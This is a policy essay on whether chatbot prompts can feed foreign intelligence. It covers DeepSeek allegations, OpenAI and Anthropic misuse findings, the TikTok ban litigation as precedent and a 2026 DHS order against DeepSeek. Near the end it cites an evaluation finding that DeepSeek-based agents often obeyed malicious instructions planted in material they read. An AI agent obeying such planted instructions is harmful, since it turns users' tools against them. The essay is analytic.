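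Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a real example of learning about research programs from chatbot use. The company searched 30 days of activity it had linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One researcher who used Claude to write quarterly progress reports told Claude to keep the descriptions vague, but Anthropic could still identify the kind of work and tell that it belonged to a national research program.

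Plans leak when people ask a chatbot to draft, translate or polish documents that nobody outside the office has seen. A request to soften the third paragraph of a sanctions announcement reveals the announcement. An intelligence service would need to read such prompts within days, because they lose their value quickly and a log obtained six months later would be mostly out of date.

Prompts useful for stealing technology contain source code, specifications or error messages, often pasted in by an engineer seeking help with a fault. A fragment of code is seldom enough for a rival to rebuild a product. A password or access key in the same prompt can be more useful, because it may let a thief into the system that holds the rest of the code.

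Prompts don't need to be as sensitive to be useful for deceiving a particular person. Someone who asks a chatbot to answer a supplier's email reveals who the supplier is, that an invoice is unpaid, and how they write. A forger could use these details in a fake message that the recipient would have little reason to doubt.

### Finding 100,000 messages among 2 billion

A chat log is of little use to an intelligence service that cannot find the valuable messages in it. In an invented example, a chatbot has ten million users who send 2 billion messages a month, of which 100,000 are valuable. The intelligence service's filter catches 95% of the valuable messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

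That filter would flag 2.1 million messages, of which only 95,000 (4.5%) would be valuable. Reading them all at a minute per message would keep about 220 people busy full time.

Now suppose the service first identifies the 50,000 users who matter, such as officials and defence engineers, and that they send all the valuable messages. These users send 10 million messages a month. The same filter still catches 95,000 valuable messages but wrongly flags only about 9,900, so about 91% of what it flags is valuable. Eleven people could read all the flagged messages. To do as well on the full log, the filter could wrongly flag only one in 200,000 worthless messages.

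Data about who users are is as useful to an intelligence service as the content of their messages. For example, the names and email addresses that an attacker stole from OpenAI's contractor Mixpanel could help the service build a list of people to watch. A provider's metadata could also help if it shows which accounts connect from a ministry's network.

The example makes the service's task easier by assuming that it can identify everyone who sends valuable messages. If it identified only the users who sent half of the valuable messages, about 83% of what it flagged would still be valuable, but it would miss the other half. Those might include messages from a contractor nobody had thought to list, or from a minister using a private account.

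A service without such a list could build one from the prompts themselves. In this example, one user in 200 matters but only one message in 20,000 does, so it is easier to search for people than for messages. Du and colleagues paid 59 cents to profile each Reddit user. At that price, profiling all ten million users would cost about $6 million, which a large intelligence service could afford. The service could then have a second model check everything the first flagged, which would remove most false alarms unless the two models tended to make the same mistakes.

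### The allegations against DeepSeek

Claims that China already does this should be graded by their evidence. A claim is documented if someone with access to the data has shown what happened, alleged if a source states it as fact without publishing proof, and inferred if it rests on what a company or state could do.

The best-known accusation came in April 2025 from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a US congressional committee that studies competition with China's ruling Communist Party. Under the heading "Spying", the committee wrote that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, and called the app and website "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering".

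This accusation is based on DeepSeek's privacy policy, the China Mobile code on its login page, and the Chinese laws on cooperation with the state. DeepSeek states in the policy that it stores chats in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP inferred that data passes through China Mobile, and concedes that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". It also inferred the intelligence gathering, mainly from the laws, and did not identify any chat that a Chinese official had read.

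Two months later, an unnamed senior State Department official went further in a Reuters interview carried by the Taipei Times. The official alleged that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. "User information and statistics" could mean complete chats or a monthly count of accounts, and the users could be Chinese citizens whom Beijing already watches.

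The official also pointed to more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in the procurement records of the Chinese military and related bodies. Reuters could not verify the records. Even if they are accurate, they would show only that the military uses DeepSeek's technology, not that it reads DeepSeek's customers' prompts.

DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond. The Foreign Ministry had already said in February 2025 that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. That statement does not rule out demands that Chinese law permits.

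A State Department official may have seen secret intelligence that supports the claim, but the United States and China were in a trade dispute at the time, and the official was also accusing DeepSeek of evading American controls on chips. A year later, Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reported that Washington had held back from putting the company on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Some American officials evidently took the accusations seriously, but a plan to blacklist DeepSeek does not prove that it handed over chats. The DHS order of 2026 likewise relied on what data sent to China "could" produce.

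In November 2026, Webindia123's *Chinese AI models raise data security concerns* (2026) relayed a report by The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government. According to that report, American investigators submitted confidential information to AI services powered by the Chinese developer MiniMax, and someone accessed it weeks later despite privacy safeguards. As in the Dragos test, whoever read the prompts may have been a hacker or an intermediary rather than a state, so the report is at most a lead.

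The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. DeepSeek would have to keep any help it gave Chinese intelligence secret, and US intelligence agencies that knew of it might stay silent to protect their sources. Yet the US government has often named Chinese officers and hackers in criminal charges, and it has had almost two years to publish a case about DeepSeek.

### What American companies learned from Chinese users

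ChatGPT is a foreign-hosted chatbot for users in China, including police officers. OpenAI does not offer it there, but people reach it through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Since early 2025, OpenAI has published several accounts of what users linked to the Chinese state typed into it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the most detailed account. In mid-October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. Takaichi had criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user's six-part plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without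 its help.

OpenAI checked the status report against what was online. The user had named a hashtag, and investigators found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes mocking Takaichi. Few people had seen the memes; the most popular one on Pixiv had 108 views.

The same user's other status reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Communist Party. They mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and more than 100 tactics, including harassment of dissidents' families. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigation, told reporters that the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI could not confirm everything in the reports, and officials may exaggerate in reports to their superiors.

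This case shows that a provider can learn a state's plans from prompts. The log contained the plan about two weeks before the user reported on its progress, so anyone reading the log in real time could have warned Takaichi's office. OpenAI does not seem to have acted that fast. Its published checks date from late November, and it released the case in February.

The status reports also claimed that the operators were using DeepSeek, Qwen and other open-weight models on their own machines. At least one operator still sent the reports to an American company's public model, so giving staff a private model does not guarantee that they will all stop using public ones.

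OpenAI has published several similar cases:

- In February 2025 it described accounts that had written sales pitches for a monitoring tool. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*, the operators claimed to have used the tool to send Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West.
- OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted a proposal for a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The system would compare transport bookings with police records.
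- OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. They uploaded work reports that set out how to build fake Facebook accounts and keep them from being detected.

OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and it has a commercial interest in presenting American AI as the democratic alternative to China's. It calls its 2025 findings "a limited snapshot" and could not establish whether any Chinese agency had used the Uyghur system or the social media monitoring tool described in that report. The evidence in the Takaichi case is stronger because outsiders can look up the hashtag and the memes.

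The June 2026 report also describes fake X accounts, probably linked to one of the Chinese campaigns, that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. Claims about leaked prompts therefore need checking, whichever country's chatbot they concern.

### Chinese prompts that ended up at Anthropic

Some Chinese users exposed secrets to an American company without knowing they were using its model. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the responses. They did this to train their own models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

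One Kimi user, who Anthropic judged was probably affiliated with China's military, submitted surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. An engineer working on a system for a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords or keys from several Chinese companies.

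DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. It also forwarded working credentials for a Russian government database, which came from an IT worker handling data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry. Someone at a Chinese technology company had entered the full specifications and strategic aims of the company's flagship AI program.

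Anthropic received these prompts, so it could document their contents, but it judged the users' affiliations itself. It also competes with the companies it accuses. China's internet regulator still opened an investigation, according to people with knowledge of it cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, reports that the regulator summoned all seven companies Anthropic had named, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Neither company had commented publicly by 22 September.

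*媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that Beijing feared the exposure of sensitive military, police and company data to the American side, the same fear Washington has about DeepSeek. Sputnik also quotes a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman who urged the United States on 9 September not to smear China. She was responding to an American government statement about a different charge, that Chinese companies had copied American models "at an industrial scale", as Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) describes it. Anthropic published its findings the next day.

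Anthropic shares some of what it finds with authorities, but it is not public whether an American intelligence agency received the Chengdu data or the Russian credentials. A foreign company is documented to have read state users' prompts and recognised their importance. It remains an inference that an American or Chinese intelligence service has used such prompts.

### Why not buy or steal the data instead

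The main objection to this concern is that a hostile intelligence service does not need chatbots, because it can buy data about people's lives from brokers or break into the systems where governments and companies keep secrets.

Brokers sell a great deal of personal data. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes the American military buying location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads and, reportedly, access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The database sometimes includes people's browsing history and the contents of their communications. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought records on named American service members from brokers for as little as 12 cents each. The United States has since restricted such sales to China, but a buyer could use a front company.

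Hackers can get even more sensitive material, some of it more useful for recruiting spies than almost any chat log. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of background investigation records on 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China. The records included forms on which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use.

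Hacking has also kept working since then. Anthropic describes a hacking group, probably linked to Russian intelligence, that copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. For stealing technology or tailoring a deception to its target, a full mailbox is usually more useful than a chat log because it contains attachments and other people's replies.

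| Source | What it reveals best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data brokers' files | Movements, purchases, contact details | Little about what a person is working on |
| Stolen personnel records | Job, clearance, family, past debts | Start to go out of date after the theft |
| Hacked mailboxes | Correspondence and finished documents | Requires a break-in, which the victim may discover |
| Chatbot prompts | Drafts, doubts, current problems | Hard to tell real plans from hypothetical ones |

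Prompts can add information that people have not yet told anyone else. A location record might show that an engineer visited a rival company's office, while a chat might show that the engineer was unsure whether to take a job there and why. Takaichi's opponents asked a chatbot for help with their plan while they were still designing it. Search histories also reveal people's questions, but chatbot users typically explain the background and then argue with the answer.

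That advantage is limited because people also ask chatbots to invent stories, test arguments they reject and solve problems for friends, so an analyst could easily mistake a novelist for a conspirator. Emails and personnel files are easier to trust because they record what someone sent or formally declared.

Stolen and bought records would also make prompts more useful. In the invented example, the hard part was finding the 50,000 people who mattered. A stolen list of employees with security clearances would make that much easier. An intelligence service could match the names with the email addresses and phone numbers on chatbot accounts, then read only those people's chats.

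The strength of the objection depends on how hard it is for the service to get the prompts. China would have to hack an American provider to read an official's ChatGPT history, and might find the official's email easier to reach and just as useful. But it could demand DeepSeek's logs, which might be worth doing even if they added only a little to what it knows.

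## What the TikTok case established

TikTok made the same objection to the US Supreme Court in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), arguing that China was unlikely to demand the video app's user data because it had better ways to get information about Americans. The Court rejected this argument and upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose access to the American market. By then the dispute had lasted more than four years, and the US government had considered several remedies that people now propose for chatbots.

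### Project Texas

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's US operations. ByteDance sued, and in 2021 and 2022 it negotiated with the Biden administration over an agreement that would let it keep those operations. It proposed to store American users' data with Oracle, an American cloud company, and to have a separate US unit control access to it. Oracle would also inspect the app's source code for hidden ways of sending data out. The plan became known as Project Texas, and ByteDance began to carry it out before the government had agreed to it.

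Storing American data separately is of little use if employees copy it into other systems. Patrick Spaulding Ryan, who led TikTok's security compliance until June 2022, told Fortune (2024) that TikTok's staff routinely shared US user data in messaging and product management software that ByteDance controlled. They did this while testing features and fixing faults, and it made the data accessible to ByteDance workers in China. Ryan left as Project Texas was starting, so his account mostly covers the period before it, but a second former employee who stayed until early 2023 supported his account.

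FDD (2026), a brief from the American think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, repeats allegations that ByteDance's employees could still access American data under Project Texas. ByteDance has confirmed that employees accessed journalists' data, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*.

TikTok's code was too large to review quickly. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, cites a Justice Department official's 2024 court statement that TikTok's algorithms contained an estimated two billion lines of code. Oracle thought a review would take three years. The official doubted that even a complete review could show whether a feature's purpose was commercial or malicious. Markey adds that an urgent security fix from ByteDance would force reviewers to choose between checking it properly and protecting users quickly.

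US officials concluded that the plan did not reduce the risk enough, and the talks stalled. According to the government, ByteDance had refused to stop collecting American data or sending it to China to train the algorithm that chooses videos. The government also expected difficulty monitoring what ByteDance and its American subsidiary shared with each other. A federal appeals court later rejected TikTok's argument that the proposed agreement would have been enough, the Yale Journal on Regulation reports.

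A Project Texas for DeepSeek would have similar problems. Keeping chat logs in Dallas would achieve little if the model still ran in China, because every prompt would still go there. Even if the model ran in Dallas, engineers in Hangzhou would probably want the logs to fix faults and train new models. Any log they opened would be within reach of Chinese law.

### The divest-or-ban law

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which bars app stores from offering a banned app or its updates and bars hosting companies from running it. The law does not prohibit people from using the app. A company that breaks the law can owe up to $5,000 for each American user, or up to $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million users.

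An app can avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The president must determine that the sale ends foreign control and rules out any "operational relationship" between the app's US business and its former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data.

The law applies to companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as foreign-controlled if it is based in one of those countries, if owners based there hold at least 20% of it, or if it is subject to the direction or control of a person or company based there. DeepSeek would clearly qualify. So would the Singapore company that provides Kimi, if Moonshot's Beijing company owns at least 20% of it or directs it.

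Because the law names ByteDance, it covers every app ByteDance operates, whatever the app does. ByteDance's video editor, CapCut, went offline with TikTok in January 2025. The law would also cover a ByteDance chatbot such as Doubao without a further decision by the president, even if none of the chatbot's users posted anything in public.

For other companies' apps, the president must give public notice, report to Congress and determine that the app is a significant threat to national security. The operator must also be a "covered company", meaning that its app has more than a million monthly users, lets them generate, share and view content, and allows some users to see what others have produced.

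This last condition is hard to apply to chatbots, because normally only the user sees a chat. The government could argue that a button for sharing chats by public link satisfies it, since the condition can be met even if few users share anything. A provider could respond by removing the button. No court has settled the question, so a new law that named chatbots would be a safer basis for a ban.

The ban would also have less effect on a chatbot whose servers are in China than on TikTok, which depended on American hosting and network companies, including Oracle, Amazon and Akamai. DeepSeek's app would disappear from American app stores, but anyone could still open its website. The law might not stop American developers from forwarding their customers' prompts to DeepSeek either, because they would be distributing their own apps.

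### What the Supreme Court decided

The Court ruled on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing the case and two days before the ban took effect. All nine justices agreed that the law did not violate the First Amendment. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech enough to need justification. It then applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important government aim unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

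The government had given two reasons for the law: China could collect Americans' data, and it could secretly manipulate what they watched. The Court relied only on the first and found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. It noted that TikTok's data could include precise location, private messages and typing patterns. If a user shared a phone's contact list, TikTok could also get the names, photos and job titles of people who had never used the app. The government feared that China would use such data to track federal employees, collect material for blackmail and spy on companies.

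TikTok did not seriously dispute that the data could be used this way, but argued that China probably would not demand it. The Court replied that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, especially on national security. Even if China had not yet used ByteDance to get the data, the Court found that the fear that it might was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, including China's long record of collecting data on Americans.

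This reasoning would help the government defend a law restricting a Chinese chatbot, even without a confirmed case of Chinese intelligence reading prompts. But the ruling is not evidence that China has read TikTok's data, let alone DeepSeek's. The justices decided whether Congress could act on the risk, and they did not consider the classified evidence the government had submitted.

The Court also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision. It wrote that collecting data is common, but that TikTok's scale, its exposure to Chinese control and the sensitivity of its data together justified treating it differently. A law against any other speaker would require "a distinct inquiry". The government could argue more strongly that a chatbot's data is sensitive, but its argument about scale would be weaker because no Chinese chatbot is known to have close to 170 million American users. If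 Congress justified a chatbot law by citing Chinese propaganda in the chatbot's answers, the law would also lose the advantage of a justification unrelated to content.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but argued in a separate opinion that milder remedies would fail. A warning to users would not protect the people in their contact lists. Chatbot warnings have the same limit, because a colleague whose salary appears in a prompt never sees them. A ban on sending data abroad would be hard to enforce because the software was so large and Chinese agents would not fear American penalties. Enforcement might also require the US government to monitor Americans' data itself. Gorsuch did not know whether the law would work and suggested that a determined adversary might replace one lost app with another.

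### Five delays and a joint venture

TikTok went offline in the United States on 18 January 2025 and returned within hours, after Trump, then president-elect, promised more time. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. Trump ordered five delays, on 20 January, 4 April, 19 June, 16 September and 25 September. According to *Tan v. Trump* (2026), a lawsuit that challenges the eventual deal, Trump never made the required certifications.

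The app stores and hosts still risked enormous fines if a later government enforced the law, so the Justice Department wrote to them. According to the text it released, the department told Apple that the company had broken no law and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. Savage lists similar letters to Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) called the legal theory behind the letters a radical view of presidential power. The ban, which Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld, had almost no practical effect for a year.

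The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together own 45% of the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). TechInformed reports that affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1% and ByteDance 19.9%, just below the law's 20% threshold. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put the value of the US business at about $14 billion.

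| Part of the US business | Who runs it |
|---|---|
| User data | Joint venture, in Oracle's US cloud |
| Content moderation and software checks | Joint venture |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns and licenses it; the joint venture retrains it on US data |
| Advertising, online shopping and marketing | TikTok's global business, which ByteDance owns |
| Making the US app work with the global one | TikTok's global business |

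Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, notes that the joint venture closely resembles Project Texas, the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The main difference is that ByteDance would still have owned the unit that guarded the data under Project Texas, whereas the joint venture has a majority-American board that ByteDance cannot replace. An American manager who refuses a request from Beijing is therefore safer than before. The other safeguards are still Oracle's cloud, code review and outside audits.

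Whether the deal satisfies the law is disputed. ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture, and the head of TikTok's global business sits on the venture's board. Markey argues that this is the kind of continuing relationship Congress wanted to end, and in May he asked the venture what data goes back to ByteDance. The public cannot check because, as Sherman (2026) points out, the terms of the deal are not public.

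A former employee who joined the lawsuit under the name John Doe alleges that ByteDance's staff still ask for and receive aggregated data on American users. Doe also describes shared software, AI models and personnel. These are untested claims from someone who lost a job and says the deal reduced the value of their ByteDance shares. Aggregated data is also much less revealing than individual records. In May, the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the investors had sued too late and lacked standing, according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026). No ruling has been reported.

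The government has since allowed TikTok back onto its own devices. A separate 2022 law bans any version of TikTok from federal devices if it comes from ByteDance or "an entity owned by" it. A July opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), interprets "owned" to mean "controlled", so a 19.9% stake does not count. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026), issued by the White House budget director on 10 August, withdrew the instructions that had enforced the ban.

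In a piece included in *Bytedance stories*, by Masnick, Bode and Gellis, the technology site Techdirt objected that a plain reading of the 2022 law still bans the app. A bigger weakness is that the opinion's account of how the venture protects data relies on a letter from the venture's own chief lawyer, in which the lawyer states that ByteDance's systems and staff may not directly access the protected data. Social Media Today reports that the venture has also earned a standard security certificate, but the certificate covers how the venture manages security and is not a public account of what ByteDance receives. Calli Schroeder, quoted in EPIC's *FedScoop* (2026), saw "very little benefit for very high risk" in putting TikTok on government phones.

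### The Irish decision on remote access

European regulators acted against TikTok under data protection law. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), which supervises TikTok for the European Union, announced a €530 million fine on 2 May 2025. Of this, €485 million was for unlawful transfers of European users' data to China. The other €45 million was for a privacy policy that had failed to name China or explain that staff there could read the data.

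TikTok stored the data in Singapore and the United States, and employees in China accessed it remotely. According to PPC Land, the Commission ruled that such remote access is itself a transfer, because the data is in effect processed where the person viewing it is. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), called the case the first on data transfers to concern remote access rather than storage, and the first to concern China.

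European law allows such transfers to a country the EU has not approved only if the company shows that the data will have essentially the same protection there as in Europe. TikTok relied on standard contract terms and extra safeguards. Yet in its own legal assessment, it identified Chinese laws that differ materially from European standards, including the Counter-Espionage Law and the National Intelligence Law. TikTok argued that these laws did not apply to remote access. The Commission found that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk and so could not show that its safeguards worked. Like the Supreme Court's ruling, the decision did not depend on proof that Chinese authorities had obtained any data.

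Throughout the inquiry, which began in September 2021, TikTok told the Commission that it stored no European data in China. In April 2025 it admitted that this was wrong. In February it had discovered a limited amount of European data on Chinese servers, which it said it had since deleted. In July 2025 the Commission opened a second inquiry to examine that storage. A large company under investigation was wrong for more than three years about where its data was, so chatbot customers have reason not to put much trust in a privacy policy's statement about storage.

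The Commission gave TikTok six months from the end of the appeal period to comply or suspend the transfers. It issued this order even after considering Project Clover, TikTok's European counterpart to Project Texas. The Irish Times (2025) reported that TikTok said it would appeal, but no outcome has been reported.

Under the ruling, a Chinese chatbot provider transfers European chats to China whenever an engineer in Beijing opens one, even if it stores them in Frankfurt. The same reasoning applies to an American engineer in Seattle, although the EU has approved transfers to the United States.

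### How chatbots differ from TikTok

The TikTok remedies would work differently on chatbots, mainly because of four differences.

| | TikTok | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | Viewing habits, location, contacts, private messages | Questions, drafts and documents; for agents, also files and mail |
| Speech at stake | Posts that reach a public audience | Mostly private requests and answers |
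| Cost of switching | Creators lose their followers | Users lose their chat history and settings |
| Copies that others can run | None | Open-weight models |

IAPS argues that hosted agents such as Kimi Claw could be a greater national security risk than TikTok if many people adopted them. It reasons that TikTok collects browsing behaviour and preferences from one app, while an agent can access data from across a person's digital life. This understates what TikTok collects, since the Supreme Court's list went well beyond viewing habits. But the argument is convincing for a user who gives an agent full access, because the agent can read a whole mailbox and run commands on the user's computer.

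The claim is unproven for the country as a whole. If an agent had 100,000 American users, TikTok would still have 1,700 times as many. A foreign intelligence service interested in a particular official would be far more likely to find them on TikTok. An agent with few permissions, or a chatbot used for recipes, may also reveal less than TikTok does.

IAPS has better support for its warning that restrictions become harder as a service gains users. Trump tried to force TikTok's sale in 2020, then kept the app running in 2025 when the law would have shut it down. A government that wants to restrict a Chinese AI agent would meet less resistance if it acted while few people depended on the agent.

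A chatbot ban would probably burden speech less than a TikTok ban, because few people use chatbots to reach an audience. It would still burden some speech, because people use chatbots to create content and receive information, both of which the Supreme Court counted among the interests at stake for TikTok's users.

A ban harms users less when they can easily switch to another chatbot, but switching also makes the ban easier to defeat. As the TikTok deadline approached in January 2025, hundreds of thousands of Americans joined RedNote, another Chinese app, much as Gorsuch feared. Someone who loses access to DeepSeek can switch to Kimi or Qwen within a minute, so a ban on one company's chatbot might only move the prompts to another Chinese company.

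An American company that runs DeepSeek's open-weight model can give its customers much of the data protection that Congress wanted from the TikTok sale, without a forced sale. ByteDance did not release its algorithm for others to run, so the TikTok joint venture has to license it and keep dealing with ByteDance. An American company can download DeepSeek's weights and run them without any continuing relationship with DeepSeek. It also chooses the software around the model, so it does not have to search billions of lines of the developer's code for a hidden connection to China.

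## Government bans and blocks on chatbots

Few governments have tried to stop the public from using a foreign chatbot. Most have restricted only their own staff and suppliers, which is quicker and raises fewer free speech questions than the TikTok law did. A ban can apply to official devices, purchasing, app stores, networks or the provider's right to process data.

| What the ban acts on | Who must obey | What it stops | What it misses |
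|---|---|---|---|
| Official devices | Public employees | Use of the app or website on work equipment | Private phones |
| Purchasing | Agencies and their suppliers | New contracts for the product | Free apps, and whatever suppliers use for other customers |
| App stores | Apple, Google and other stores | New downloads | The website, and apps already on phones |
| Networks | Internet companies or office IT departments | Connections to the provider's servers | VPNs, and other services that forward prompts |
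| Right to process data | The provider | Lawful handling of residents' data | A provider that ignores the order from abroad |

Device and procurement bans protect government documents better than they protect the officials who write them, because an official who cannot open DeepSeek at the office can still enter private information into it on a personal phone.

The other three kinds also apply to the public, but a government needs others to carry them out, such as Apple, an internet company or the chatbot's provider.

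### The American order against DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026 the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published a notice from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announcing an order on DeepSeek (document 2026-21447). The order, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to take their products off lists of approved purchases. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

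DHS used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude a risky supplier from all its agencies at once. *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) explains the procedure. Anyone can report a supplier to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies. The council reviews public and non-public information and makes a recommendation. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The supplier can challenge an order only in the federal appeals court in Washington.

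The government hardly used this power for years. Its first order became public in September 2025 and excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence agencies' contracts, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*.

DeepSeek would probably struggle to overturn the order against it. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the same appeals court read the 2018 act broadly and upheld the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. That case also shows the government can use the act against an American AI company.

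The DeepSeek order exempts national security systems and the systems that hold the most restricted intelligence. DHS could not have covered them, because the 2018 act gives authority over them to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. The exemption therefore does not imply that DHS considers DeepSeek safe on those systems.

An agency that wanted to keep a DeepSeek product had 60 days from the order's release to ask CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, for an exception. It needed a "compelling justification", such as harm to a function essential to its mission, and had to describe any other way of reducing the risk. DHS also encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic until they had removed all DeepSeek products.

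News reports disagree about when the order took effect. Johnson writes that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered the exclusion on 26 June. But EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) reports that the signed order lists 24 July as its "Original Release Date" and that the public documents do not explain the earlier date. The Associated Press's *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) also dates the order to late July. The date in the signed text is the best evidence, so the order dates from 24 July. The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October.

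The delay mattered because the 60 days ran out on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a software company that sold them a tool built on DeepSeek may not have known to ask its customers to apply for an exception. The public documents do not show whether any agency applied, and the order contains no estimate of its cost.

### The reasons for the order

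Mullin's warning that prompts could give China "actionable intelligence" was one of several reasons for the order. Other reasons were that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that it collects personal information through its accounts and may "digitally fingerprint" users, and that its models might contain malware or other weaknesses.

DHS based these reasons largely on public material. The order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, the House committee's 2025 report and NowSecure's test of the iPhone app. As EconoTimes notes, the order reports no confirmed breach, so the warning about actionable intelligence is a prediction, though a plausible one. The council may have seen stronger evidence in secret. A government also needs less proof to choose its own suppliers than to ban the public from using an app. The order does not bind private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea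 Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

Johnson points out that the concerns about privacy and mass data collection behind the order could extend to other Chinese models and to American ones, yet the order names only DeepSeek. It would not stop an agency from replacing DeepSeek with Kimi, whose provider also stores chats in China, though the agency's own security rules might well do so.

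Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded on the day of publication that China opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect the rights of Chinese companies. China keeps American chatbots away from its own public, which weakens her complaint. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

### Products built on DeepSeek

The order never defines "DeepSeek implementation" or uses the word "weights", according to The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), a machine-written analysis based on a search of all six pages. The term therefore seems to cover both a program that sends an agency's documents to DeepSeek's servers, which is the transfer that worries DHS, and one that runs downloaded weights in Virginia and sends nothing to China.

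Under the DHS wording, models derived from DeepSeek's R1 might also count as DeepSeek implementations. DeepSeek has published smaller models that it made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. Read literally, "developed using" could also include ordinary software whose programmers had asked DeepSeek for help with the code, although DHS probably did not intend that.

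Only one of the reasons in the order, the one about malware and weaknesses in the models, applies to a copy that sends nothing to China. The order gives little evidence for it. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the only research cited for that reason concerns the iPhone app, which a company running the weights does not use. The order cites neither of the evaluations of DeepSeek's models by NIST, the US standards agency. One of them, from September 2025, would have supported DHS's case, though the weakness it found does not send prompts to China. In that evaluation, agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading.

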